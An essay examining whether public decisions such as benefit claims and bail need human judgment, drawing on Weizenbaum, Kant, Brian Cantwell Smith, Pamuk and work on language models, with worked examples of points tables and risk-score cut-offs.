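# Is human judgment necessary? Algorithmic governance and the decisions reserved for people

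## What does it mean to say that a decision needs human judgment?

Algorithmic governance is the use of algorithms by public authorities to allocate benefits, burdens and coercion. American courts consult risk scores when they set bail. Canada's immigration service has automated some of its work since 2014. Australia's benefits agency ran a scheme called Robodebt that detected supposed debts automatically and pursued many people for money they did not owe. Critics of such systems often say that the decisions need human judgment. That statement covers at least three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

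Judgment means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, though philosophers disagree about what that requires. Judgment differs from discretion, which is a legal authority to choose among several permitted outcomes. A judge could exercise discretion over a sentence without using judgment, for example by tossing a coin.

### Rules, scores and language models

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite series of steps that turns an input into an output. The software that matters here comes in three main kinds, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

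In the oldest kind, a person writes the rules by hand, stating each condition and what follows from it. The chatbot ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, worked this way. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, describes how ELIZA scanned a typed sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and applied the rules Weizenbaum had written for the keywords it found. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint about everybody could produce the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

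A statistical score takes its numbers from past cases. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a recorded fact about a person, such as age or the distance she can walk. Each w is that fact's weight, and the authority acts when s passes some threshold. If officials choose the weights, the formula is a points table, which is a hand-written rule. In a statistical score, a fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases. Neural networks use far more weights and more complicated functions, but their weights come from data in the same way. In all of these systems, a fact that has no x cannot change s, however much it matters.

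Large language models came into wide use only in this decade. Developers train a network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and the trained model can take a letter in ordinary prose as input and produce prose as output. Designers therefore don't have to anticipate each relevant fact and provide a box for it on a form. However, no one has specified the steps that lead from the letter to the output. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) attributes the opacity of these systems partly to their hidden training data and partly to the difficulty of following their internal processing.

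Any of these can produce an automated decision, which takes effect without a person deciding that case, or serve as decision support, giving a score, draft or recommendation to a person who decides. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, compares the machine in its most modest supporting role to the calculator that helps a diner work out the tip. The same weighted sum can be used either way, so the difference lies in office procedure, not in the software. That difference is easily blurred when, for example, an official signs two hundred recommended refusals in a morning, which is formally decision support but close to automation.

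### One refused benefit, three complaints

Ruth Hale, an invented claimant, has a spinal condition and applies for a disability benefit. On the form she has to state how far she can walk when she takes her prescribed medication, and she truthfully answers two hundred metres. The department's system converts her answers into six points. The benefit requires eight, so the department sends her a refusal that no official has looked at. The form has no question about the rest of her circumstances. The medication sedates her, her young son has seizures at night, and no other adult lives in the house. She therefore mostly goes without the medication, and without it she can walk about thirty metres.

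Suppose the regulations refer to mobility "with treatment", and their drafters never considered a claimant with a good reason to refuse treatment. Then no rule settles whether she qualifies, and someone has to work out what the benefit is for and whether her reason counts.

Her advocate might complain that a machine cannot exercise judgment, which we can call the capacity claim. It is plainly true of the points table, which has no entry for a sleeping child. But a clerk who saw only the completed form would have refused her too, so part of the fault lies in the input. If Hale had a blank page for comments and a language model processed them, the output might well include a sensible paragraph on why a treatment she cannot safely take should not count against her. Whether that paragraph shows judgment or only resembles it depends on what judgment is and on how the system works inside. Assessing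 the capacity claim therefore requires a philosophical account of judgment and technical knowledge of the system. A table of outcomes cannot settle it, because a lucky guess and a wise decision can have the same result.

The advocate might complain instead that machines decide worse than people. Tables of outcomes are the right evidence for this performance claim. An experienced tribunal could decide several thousand old claims afresh, with full information, and a researcher could count how often the officials' decisions and the system's decisions differed from the tribunal's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of every thousand deserving claimants the officials wrongly refuse seventy and the system forty. Hale is among the forty, and an official would have caught her case. The system still refuses thirty fewer deserving people per thousand, and each of those thirty matters as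 much as she does, so her story gives the performance claim very little support. But the test needs an agreed right answer, and members of a tribunal might disagree about a case like hers.

The remaining complaint is that a person should have decided, even if the machine decides as well or better. We can call this the reservation claim, since it reserves the decision for people. Suppose the department buys a new system that takes Hale's letter into account and matches the best officials on every test anyone can devise. It refuses her, as some of the best officials would have. She can still object that nobody weighed her son's seizures against the wording of the regulations, and that nobody has to take responsibility for the result. We cannot answer her by counting errors, because she already accepts that the system makes no more of them than the best officials do. Whether her objection succeeds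 depends on moral and political arguments about what an authority owes the people it has power over. It also depends on facts. If the department's officials never read claimants' letters either, she has less reason to complain about the switch to a machine.

Of the three claims, only the reservation claim holds however much machines improve. The performance claim fails once the machine makes fewer errors than officials do. The capacity claim is not enough to justify keeping a person in charge, even if some people are right that no machine could ever exercise judgment. A machine without judgment might still get cases right as often as people do. Anyone who still wanted a person in charge would then have to explain why it matters how a decision is made when the results are equally good, and that explanation would be an argument for reservation.

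*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, a position paper about language models trained on court judgments, separates the two kinds of objection. It argues that judges in common law systems shape the law as well as apply it, and that current models are far from having the faculties this requires. It also argues that difficulties would remain even for a model with human-level abilities. Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gives a general reason why they might, which is that procedures matter as well as their outcomes.

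Defenders of machine decisions deny that human judgment has any value beyond producing better decisions. Cox (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, sets out their argument that the human mind is also a black box and that people, too, are biased and fail to respect dignity, so the objections show only a need for better decisions, whether from people or machines. On this view, the limits on machines are technical and will recede. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether every one of Hale's objections can be restated as a way in which the decision was worse. If so, the reservation claim reduces to the performance claim. Cox thinks neither camp should be comfortable, and offers defenders of machines a new reason to doubt that explanation favours human decision-makers, and their opponents a new reason to doubt the argument from better decisions.

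### Weizenbaum's "ought"

The modern version of the question goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, and his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). ELIZA's best-known script parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved, "conversing with the computer as if it were a person", in words that Berry quotes. He came to believe that his colleagues were asking the wrong question. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him asking instead whether it is appropriate to delegate a previously human function to a machine, whatever the machine can do.

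In the book's central passage, which Berry reproduces, Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of the decisions may even be correct. But he says they will be correct "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that the limits on what computers should do are ethical, and that we can state them only in terms of "oughts".

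Why should nobody accept the bases? Weizenbaum had several reasons, and they are not equally strong.

Weizenbaum thought that machines stand outside human life. He wrote that their intelligence, however great, would be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*). An official considering Hale's claim has been tired and may have sat up with a sick child, while a machine has at most a description of such nights. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, connects this with his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing is the product of judgment and can take in emotion and other non-mathematical factors. He borrowed some of this from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, and in the book he quoted her remark about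 policy makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

His argument about responsibility is more developed, and he published it before the book. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, drew on the target selection systems used by American forces in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers built these over many years and then moved on, and by the time the systems were in use, nobody understood them. Decisions then rested on criteria that no one knew explicitly and no one could safely change, since a substantial change might stop the system from working. No human was still responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody had a basis for challenging it. He compared this with his father's habit of ending arguments by announcing "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values, and disagree.

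This is a good argument, but it supports only part of Weizenbaum's conclusion. The same essay makes an exception for Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, because a user who thinks one of its results is wrong is (program errors aside) disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory. By that standard, the points table used to refuse Ruth Hale does rather well, provided that the department publishes it. She can read how many points two hundred metres earns and argue that the number, or the question behind it, is a bad one. She would have much less to argue with if a neural network had made the decision. So the argument applies mainly to systems that nobody understands.

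The book's best-known line, which Berry also reproduces, similarly draws a moral conclusion from a capacity claim. Because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that the argument would fail if a computer became wise. Elsewhere Weizenbaum makes the full reservation claim, that only humans ought to attempt certain acts of thought "however intelligent machines may be made to be". He supports this mainly with the thought about alien intelligence, but he asserts more than he proves. A critic can answer that the proper basis for refusing a benefit is the law and the facts, and that it need not matter what sort of thing applies the law to the facts.

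He also worried about how relying on computers affects people. He argued that computers reinforced pressures already driving people towards a "mechanistic image" of themselves, and he expected such side effects to matter more than the direct effects. This reason would still apply however much the machines improved, and might even become stronger as they did. But it is a prediction about culture, and the reactions to ELIZA are weak evidence for such a broad one.

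Contemporaries had trouble separating what computers can do from what they should do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and read it as arguing, among its main points, that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that McCarthy had misread him. If the book had one main point, he said, it was that no single way of seeing the world, whether science, religion or the computer metaphor, is enough to understand it. Loeb, a historian of technology who studied Weizenbaum's letters to the social critic Lewis Mumford, places him in a wider community of critics, which suggests he was less solitary than his later reputation implies.

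Berry updates the argument by proposing that "uncomputable" should have an ethical as well as a mathematical sense, covering matters that a society considers inappropriate for computation even when computing them is technically possible. Deciding which matters those are is as much a question for law and politics as for computer science, and two recent works address it from a legal and political perspective. Norman Spaulding's chapter "Is Human Judgment Necessary?", in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das, examines how algorithms displace human judgment and whether people with the power to decide may delegate it to a machine. Zeynep Pamuk's essay "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment", in *Ethics and International Affairs* (2023), discusses what judgment is and whether a machine could exercise it.

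## Can a machine exercise judgment?

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument that rules can never replace judgment. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he defined judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. If somebody wrote down rules for doing this, applying those rules would take the same ability again, and so on without end.

This regress can arise in the case of Ruth Hale, the invented claimant who mostly avoids her medication because it sedates her and her son has seizures at night. Under the regulations, officials must assess how far she can walk "with treatment". The department could issue guidance that treatment counts only if the claimant can reasonably take it, but an official would then have to decide what is reasonable for a lone parent. Further guidance might list the circumstances that excuse a claimant, including "caring for a child at night",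 and somebody would have to decide whether lying awake in case of a seizure is caring. Each round of guidance settles some claims and adds new words for officials to apply.

Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, concludes that at some level a person must simply see whether a case fits a rule. Kant called this a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He said that a doctor or judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them.

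In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished two kinds of judgment. Determinative judgment starts from a rule and places a case under it, while reflective judgment starts from a case and looks for a rule. Deciding Hale's claim seems to require some of each, because the drafters wrote a rule without thinking of anyone like her. This mix may be normal, since Allison argues that for Kant even ordinary judgments about experience involve some reflection.

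### What the regress proves

The regress proves that something has to apply rules without consulting a further rule, but not that this something must be a mind. A pocket calculator also ends the regress, since pressing a key closes a circuit that responds without applying a further rule. The department's points table ends it in the same way once a programmer has coded it, because the code runs on circuits too. But the software cannot turn Hale's life into "two hundred metres". She did that herself when she filled in the form, answering a question that an official had worded years before. So most of the judging in her case happened before the software ran, and the people who did it did not know they were judging her claim.

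Kant's argument applies even less to a trained model, which doesn't work by applying explicit rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, separates three senses in which a system might know a rule. It might store the rule as a statement and retrieve it when needed, as older expert systems did. It might merely conform to the rule. This sense is weak because the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may conform equally to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and one about pupil shape. The intermediate sense is what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, where nothing in the system states the rule but some internal structure corresponding to it causes the behaviour.

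Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge. Part of her evidence is an experiment in which researchers located a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris and changed it to Berlin. The model then gave answers that fitted the new location, for example that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. She calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

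If she is right, a trained model gets from a case to a verdict without consulting a rule for applying rules, which is what stopping the regress requires. But a thermostat does that too, and Kant had in mind a talent for getting cases right. A response made without such a rule can also be right for irrelevant reasons. Budding mentions a vision model that correctly labelled pictures of horses because they all carried the same watermark. To find out whether a machine judges, we therefore need an account of what judgment involves besides responding without a rule.

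### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, gave a demanding account of judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning", by which he meant manipulating representations without commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He took the word from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning". In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, Smith applied it both to programs with hand-written rules and to neural networks. He thought the networks still only reckon, but do so far better because they keep details that a short list of concepts would throw away.

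Smith defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", fitted to the situation. He set several conditions that any system would have to meet to have judgment, but did not claim that only humans ever could.

A judging system must be directed at the world and not merely at its own inputs. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer has no means of understanding that anything is different. It cannot distinguish the particular stick from the description "what is in the drive". A person might well be fooled too, but would understand what had gone wrong once told. Programming the computer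 to check a serial number wouldn't satisfy Smith, since a serial number is another description and the trickster could copy it.

A closely related condition is that the system must know the difference between an object and a representation of it, and defer to the object when the two conflict. Suppose an official's file lists Hale as living with another adult, but Hale says they stopped living together in March. An official with judgment recognizes that the file may be wrong and tries to find out.

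The system must also be able to tell the actual from the possible and the impossible. *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's short statement of the argument in Scientific American, gives the example of a cup of coffee. If the cup on his desk seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it, because cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. He would treat the apparent impossibility as a sign of his own mistake and try to correct it.

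Finally, the system must "give a damn", a phrase Smith borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland. It must have something at stake and care whether it is right.

Smith thought the conditions come together in registration, his term for how a thinker divides the world into objects and properties. No scheme for doing this captures everything relevant, so a system with judgment must keep checking whether its scheme suits the situation. He suggested that we leave children in the care of adults because an older child left in charge might let something terrible happen and protest, "But I did everything you said!" Hale's refusal fits this description fairly well. The points table registers a claimant as a distance and a few other facts, and it cannot detect that those are the wrong facts for her.

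Before Smith, Weizenbaum denied in 1976 that "judgment" was the proper word for a computer's decisions. *Judging Computation* quotes his reason, which was that each decision would result from a logical process with only one possible outcome. That reason doesn't fit language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. The same letter from Hale could produce different replies on different days, but nobody would call the system wiser because of that variation. Smith's conditions are better because they concern a system's relation to the world, whether or not its output is predictable.

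They are also hard to interpret. Keer, who is sympathetic, complains that she often cannot tell whether Smith is describing a specific mechanism or suggesting a theory that has yet to be worked out. The USB stick example is fairly specific. But Smith also wrote that judgment is something like *phronesis*, Aristotle's practical wisdom, and involves prudence and even virtue. Even a foolish and selfish person can tell a USB stick from a description of it, so Smith's "judgment" covers both a basic grip on reality, which nearly every adult has, and a wisdom that few people sustain.

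### Pamuk's objections

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment*, finds Smith's account attractive as an ideal but doubts that it tells anyone where to use AI. Smith admitted that people often fall short of the standard, and that public debate seems to be getting worse by it. He took some comfort in the fact that people still complain, since this means they haven't forgotten the norm. Pamuk does not find this reassuring. If people regularly fail to use judgment, their capacity for it is a weak reason for always keeping a person involved. We would need to know how often they use it well, and what happens when they don't.

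Pamuk is also suspicious of how definitions of intelligence change. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people regarded feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the foundation of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed it as mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence by abilities such as abstract thinking and learning, which AI now displays to an impressive degree, and newer definitions stress whatever AI still lacks. This history is a good reason to ask why Smith chose these conditions and not others. Pamuk says he never justifies the choice by comparing his view with its rivals. But the history doesn't show that he chose wrongly, because people may have been mistaken to treat arithmetic as a sign of intelligence and learned this when machines took it over.

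Smith concluded from his account that, until AI is genuinely intelligent, we should use it only where we are prepared to take responsibility for every step it takes and every piece of data it relies on. A strict reading of this rule would forbid nearly all use of neural networks, since nobody can inspect every step, while a looser one would permit almost any use as long as an official signed a statement accepting responsibility.

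Smith also gave no test for telling which tasks need judgment, though he was "terrified" that people would give such tasks to reckoning systems. Pamuk points out that much of the reasoning people do at work is closer to reckoning. Some tasks may also come to look like reckoning only after a machine does them well. An office that sorted its tasks by intuition would therefore count fewer of them as needing judgment each time it bought new software.

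Pamuk also argues that the division between judgment and reckoning depends on an existentialist outlook, which prizes authentic engagement with the world and which Smith never defends. A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences, so finding it is a problem of maximisation under constraints, which requires data but no particular stance towards the world. Hobbes, who identified reason with reckoning, would not accept the division either. Pamuk even suggests that some followers of John Rawls might be interested in algorithms, because an algorithm might be better at applying his difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

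This objection only partly succeeds. Utilitarians do need data, but somebody or something has to decide what to record. If the form has no space for the boy's seizures, even the most careful maximisation will leave them out. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to want the ability Smith describes, to notice when a scheme has missed something important. But she would value it only for its results, and would hand the work to a machine that noticed such things more reliably. She has no need for Smith's claim that a decision-maker must care.

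Smith also feared that people, impressed by machines, would come to expect human thinking to resemble reckoning. Moser and colleagues (2021), writing about business education, similarly fear that replacing judgment with algorithmic reckoning could change morality itself, perhaps irreversibly. Pamuk's last objection is that critics of technocracy described calculation displacing judgment well before today's AI. She leaves open whether AI is a product of that trend or whether some deeper economic or social change produced both. If she is right about the order of events, removing the software from a benefits office might not bring much judgment back, because the clerks would still have the points table.

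### Deciding by the cost of error

Pamuk proposes replacing Smith's division with a comparison of how likely people and machines are to make mistakes in a given type of decision, and how bad those mistakes would be. On this view, AI does not need to care about our survival if its reckoning is good enough to secure it. She adds that AI did not, for the time being, seem cruel or self-interested, so some decisions that appear to need judgment might go better without a person.

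We can write the proposal as a sum. For each decision-maker, take every kind of error *i*, and multiply its probability by its cost:

expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The decision then goes to whoever has the lower total, and counting the harm done by each error can change who that is. Suppose, as before, that officials wrongly refuse seventy deserving claimants in every thousand and the department's system wrongly refuses forty. Suppose also that the officials' mistakes are mostly routine ones, which an appeal corrects after a month. The system's mistakes fall on people in unusual circumstances, and take two months to correct because the appeal form leaves out the same facts. The officials' errors then leave claimants without money for a total of seventy months and the system's for eighty, so the system does more harm even though it makes fewer mistakes.

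Whether people or machines make fewer mistakes is a question for experiments, but better measurements wouldn't remove the proposal's other difficulties. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error and how to compare, say, a month without money with an undeserved payment, and no rule settles that. This is a little like Kant's regress, since it takes judgment to apply a formula for deciding which decisions need judgment. But Pamuk could accept this, because the department would need judgment when it designed the comparison, perhaps once every few years, but not again for each claimant.

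A harder problem is that the probabilities come from past cases. Smith valued judgment mainly because the next case may not fit the scheme used to record earlier ones. If a new illness appears with symptoms that vary from day to day, last year's error rates are a poor guide to how a system will treat the people who have it. Officials might also do badly, but one might notice that the form no longer made sense. Pamuk's test can allow for this by giving heavy weight to failures in unfamiliar cases. But it cannot predict how often such cases will arise, and it counts only the errors that somebody has thought to look for.

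Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to the "optimizing mindset" he finds among computer scientists and economists, and especially to the idea that ethics is about satisfying as many preferences as possible. Pamuk anticipates something like this objection, and wonders whether she is already thinking algorithmically by framing the problem as one of weighing. However, her test does not have to be about preferences. A person who thinks wrongful refusals are unjust can count that injustice among the harms to be weighed. But the weighing cannot include the reservation claim, because that claim doesn't depend on error.

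### Judging from other people's standpoints

The other book Pamuk discusses, Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Political Philosophy of AI*, gives judgment a political meaning, whereas Smith never mentions politics. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, follows a tradition from Aristotle to Hannah Arendt in which people develop judgment through political dealings with one another. For Arendt, who built on Kant's account of reflective judgment, a person judges by imagining how a matter looks to others who share her world, without counting their opinions or adopting the majority's. An official judging Hale's claim in this way would consider how a refusal looks to Hale and how an award looks to another claimant who takes the same drug and struggles through the day. He would then reach his own view, one he could defend to both.

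Pamuk notes that Coeckelbergh's account makes judgment even harder for AI than Smith's conditions do. AI would have to recognise that there is a world and that others share it, and understand their perspectives in discussion with them. But Coeckelbergh concedes that such judgment is rare among people, since many citizens calculate their own interests from incomplete information. Pamuk suspects that the ideal is partly elitist, and argues again that a standard which excludes most ordinary human decisions is a poor guide to which decisions AI should make.

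Pamuk nevertheless sees in Coeckelbergh's discussion a way to supply the test that Smith left out. Under this test, political decisions need judgment, and reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. Coeckelbergh does not make this distinction himself, but he regards the issues raised by AI as almost always political. Pamuk observes that judgment would therefore be needed for most, if not all, decisions involving AI.

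A line between technical and political decisions is of little use if nearly everything falls on the political side. For example, a council might use a program to route its gritting lorries on icy nights. The program has to send the lorries somewhere first, and residents have reason to disagree about whether that should be the hospital or the steep streets on the edge of town, even though finding the shortest route looks purely technical. If one political choice makes the whole system political, then the council needs judgment for gritting, and the line doesn't help it decide where judgment matters most.

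We might apply the line to single choices instead of whole systems. Setting the order of priority is then political and finding the route is technical, which seems right. But in Hale's case, officials made the political choices when they set the threshold at eight points and worded the question about walking. Checking that six is less than eight was then technical. The line therefore assigns the refusal of her claim to reckoning, although hers is just the sort of case in which people ask for judgment. To get the right result, we would have to say that her case reopened the political choice by raising a situation the drafters had not considered. That is plausible, but somebody must first notice that it has done so, and on the form she looks like any other claimant who can walk two hundred metres.

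People also disagree about what is political. A minister who wants to avoid an argument about a formula has good reason to call it technical, and deciding who is right would also be a political judgment. Even when a decision is clearly political, the line establishes only that it needs judgment, not who has the authority to exercise it.

### Do language models judge?

Smith wrote before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks his verdict still holds. She grants that reckoning systems have since won gold medals in mathematics competitions and produced complex code. But she argues that language models are handed the world "on a silver platter", in text by people who had already divided it into objects and properties. Chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires,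 but in her view they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue from the way language models work that they do not judge as people do. A model computes a probability for each possible next word given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this as a random walk on a graph of words. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one of the same probability, so they regard invented facts as part of the model's normal operation. They then divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and claim that at each stage the model does something different in kind. At the last stage, for example, the model makes another prediction where a person would weigh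 what matters. They worry that fluent answers will give readers the feeling of knowing something without having exercised any judgment.

The description of the walk accurately covers how a model produces words, but it explains very little about how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where any judging would have to happen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues assert that models work on regularities in text and not on representations of the world. The Eiffel Tower experiment counts against such an unqualified claim, since changing one stored association altered answers to questions about a walk through Berlin. Some of their examples are also unfair. They say a model that has only a transcript may take a threat for a neutral remark because it cannot hear the speaker's voice, but a clerk reading the same transcript can't hear it either, and officials decide many cases on paper. Their evidence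 that models still trail people at detecting sarcasm is better, but it concerns performance, and new models could overturn it.

On the other side, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that we should credit models with linguistic competence because they use language competently. It compares them to children, who speak well before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical. If that is right, we shouldn't require a system to answer questions about what it is doing before we accept that it can do it. This helps the case for machine judgment somewhat, since many good officials would struggle to explain how they can tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one. But a fluent person can have terrible judgment, and Smith asked for much more than using language well.

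Philosophers also disagree about what reasoning requires of anyone. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) sets out Paul Boghossian's view that to infer a conclusion, a thinker must take her premises to support it, which is part of why we can hold her responsible for reasoning badly. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply that only some inferences involve this. In most, they say, the mind has a built-in rule, which it may often fail to follow. Suppose a model produces the sentence "Hale cannot safely take the drug, so it should not count against her." On Boghossian's view, this would be an inference only if the model took the first half to support the second. On the rival view, it might be enough that the model's structure reliably leads from such reasons to such conclusions.

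Another dispute resembles Kant's regress. Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined an operation called "quus" that agrees with addition for every sum a person has done so far and gives 5 for larger ones. Her past answers fit both operations, so they can't establish that she meant "plus". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) notes that appealing to her disposition to add doesn't help, because one can then ask how she knows it is a disposition to add and not to "quadd". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) adopts the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, that answers are correct by virtue of a shared practice in which people check, correct and justify what they do. On this view, a machine whose output merely matches the pattern of addition isn't following the rule.

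By this argument, an isolated human being could not follow a rule either. If so, people and machines differ in their surroundings, which an institution can change. *Rethinking Evaluation* says that people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of earlier verdicts. But a department could send a model's refusals to a tribunal and have engineers retrain it on the decisions the tribunal reverses, and some officials never learn what happened to their own decisions on appeal. *Asymmetric Communication* could answer that engineers who retrain a model are altering it, whereas an official who accepts a correction understands that she was wrong.

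*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) doubts that the facts can decide such questions. In its experiments, artificial agents rewarded for coordinating began with no language and developed signals that they used regularly, with standards of correctness that an observer could check. According to the paper, whether the agents were following rules or merely acting in accordance with them depends on one's philosophical commitments, and the structural facts are the same either way. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, go further and question the contrast between appearance and reality that much of the debate about chatbots relies on. If they are right, "it only seems to judge" is a weaker objection than it sounds. Smith would not have agreed, since he considered telling appearance from reality part of judgment.

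The evidence that models contain structures corresponding to facts about the world makes it harder to insist that they are directed at nothing beyond their input, although storing a fact is very different from deferring to the world when the fact turns out to be wrong. The evidence has almost no bearing on Smith's condition that things must matter to the system. Conversation is a poor test of that condition because the models learned from text by people who did care about things, so we should expect them to write like someone who cares, whether or not anything matters to them. A bored official can write that way too. Smith would say that she is at least capable of caring about Hale's claim, while Pamuk would want to know how often she does.

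## How do algorithms displace human judgment?

Spaulding (2020), in *Is Human Judgment Necessary?*, argues that AI displaces human judgment even if machines never "make" judgments in any deep sense. According to the chapter's abstract, people must use judgment to design a system, but its formal workings then hide some of their most consequential choices. Machines also take over functions that used to require human judgment. Even promising tools meant to enhance judgment displace some of it in subtler ways, and in fields such as law these systems powerfully affect the "epistemological terrain" in which people judge (roughly, what they know and how they come to know it). Spaulding offers ethical, political and legal grounds for a doctrine of non-delegation, which would preserve the conditions of human judgment "in appropriate domains".

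### Choices hidden in a score

The recidivism scores that American courts consult contain several hidden choices, including the choice of what to predict. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant worries that he will commit another crime. No agency has a list of everyone who commits crimes, so developers often train the software on records of re-arrest. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, thirty out of a hundred released defendants reoffend, and that police re-arrest twenty of them where they patrol heavily and ten where they don't. If the software has any facts that distinguish the neighbourhoods, it will tend to rate people from the heavily patrolled one as twice as risky. A judge who reads "high risk" on the report can't tell from the label that someone chose to predict re-arrest instead of reoffending.

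Someone also had to choose where "high risk" begins. Suppose a score sorts eighty defendants into four groups of twenty, with a 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of re-arrest, and these estimates are perfectly accurate. If the court released everybody, the police would re-arrest two, five, ten and fifteen people from the groups, or thirty-two in all. Instead, the court detains everyone labelled "high risk".

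| "High risk" begins at | People detained | Detained people who would have had no re-arrest | Released people whom police re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| 25% | 60 | 30 | 2 |

The software and the defendants are the same in every row. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 25 per cent puts twenty more people in jail and prevents five re-arrests.

More accurate predictions wouldn't settle which row is right. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, treat AI as an improvement in prediction and use "judgment" for the work of determining payoffs, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be. This economists' sense of the word is much narrower than Smith's, but it fits the cut-off well. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have had no re-arrest, and H the harm of releasing someone whom the police do re-arrest.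 For a defendant whose chance of re-arrest is p, release has an expected harm of pH and detention an expected harm of (1 − p)D. These are equal when

p = D / (D + H)

A cut-off of 50 per cent therefore implies that a re-arrest and a needless detention are equally bad, and one of 25 per cent implies that the re-arrest is three times as bad. The formula is crude because it leaves out any harm from detaining people who would have been re-arrested. But whoever sets the cut-off has judged how bad one harm is relative to the other, perhaps without knowing it.

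Designers of medical software face similar choices. According to a reading list for Spaulding's chapter in C4E Journal, Kraemer and colleagues (2010) argue that algorithms for medical analysis can reflect their designers' values, because designers who care most about not missing a disease may build them differently from designers with other priorities. The label a user sees does not show these priorities. *The Devil in the Detail* (2022) warns that computer systems used to assist legal decisions appear neutral and value-free.

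Algorithms may move human judgment rather than remove it. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) argue that language models cannot eliminate the need for human judgment in constitutional law, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". For example, a judge who asks a chatbot what a clause means still has to decide how to word the question. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, likewise stresses how many human choices go into a machine's decision.

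Even if an algorithm only moves judgment to the people who set the cut-off, the defendant can't argue about his case with them, so Weizenbaum's worry about programmers who have moved on applies here too. But a judge who works without a score also has some sort of cut-off, which she may never have put into words and which may differ from the one in the next courtroom. A legislature could debate the three rows of the table in public before any court used the score. Publishing a score could even expose a choice that judges had been making privately for decades.

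### Work that passes to machines

Algorithms also take over whole tasks. eBay built a system for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers, and according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019), it eventually resolved more than 60 million a year, more than the entire American civil court system. It's hard to say how much human judgment this displaced, because few buyers would have sued over a small purchase, so most of these disputes would never have come before a judge. The displacement is clearer when a court adopts the method, because its cases used to get a hearing. Pew also points out that many people who use courts have no computer or fast internet connection, whereas eBay's customers were already online.

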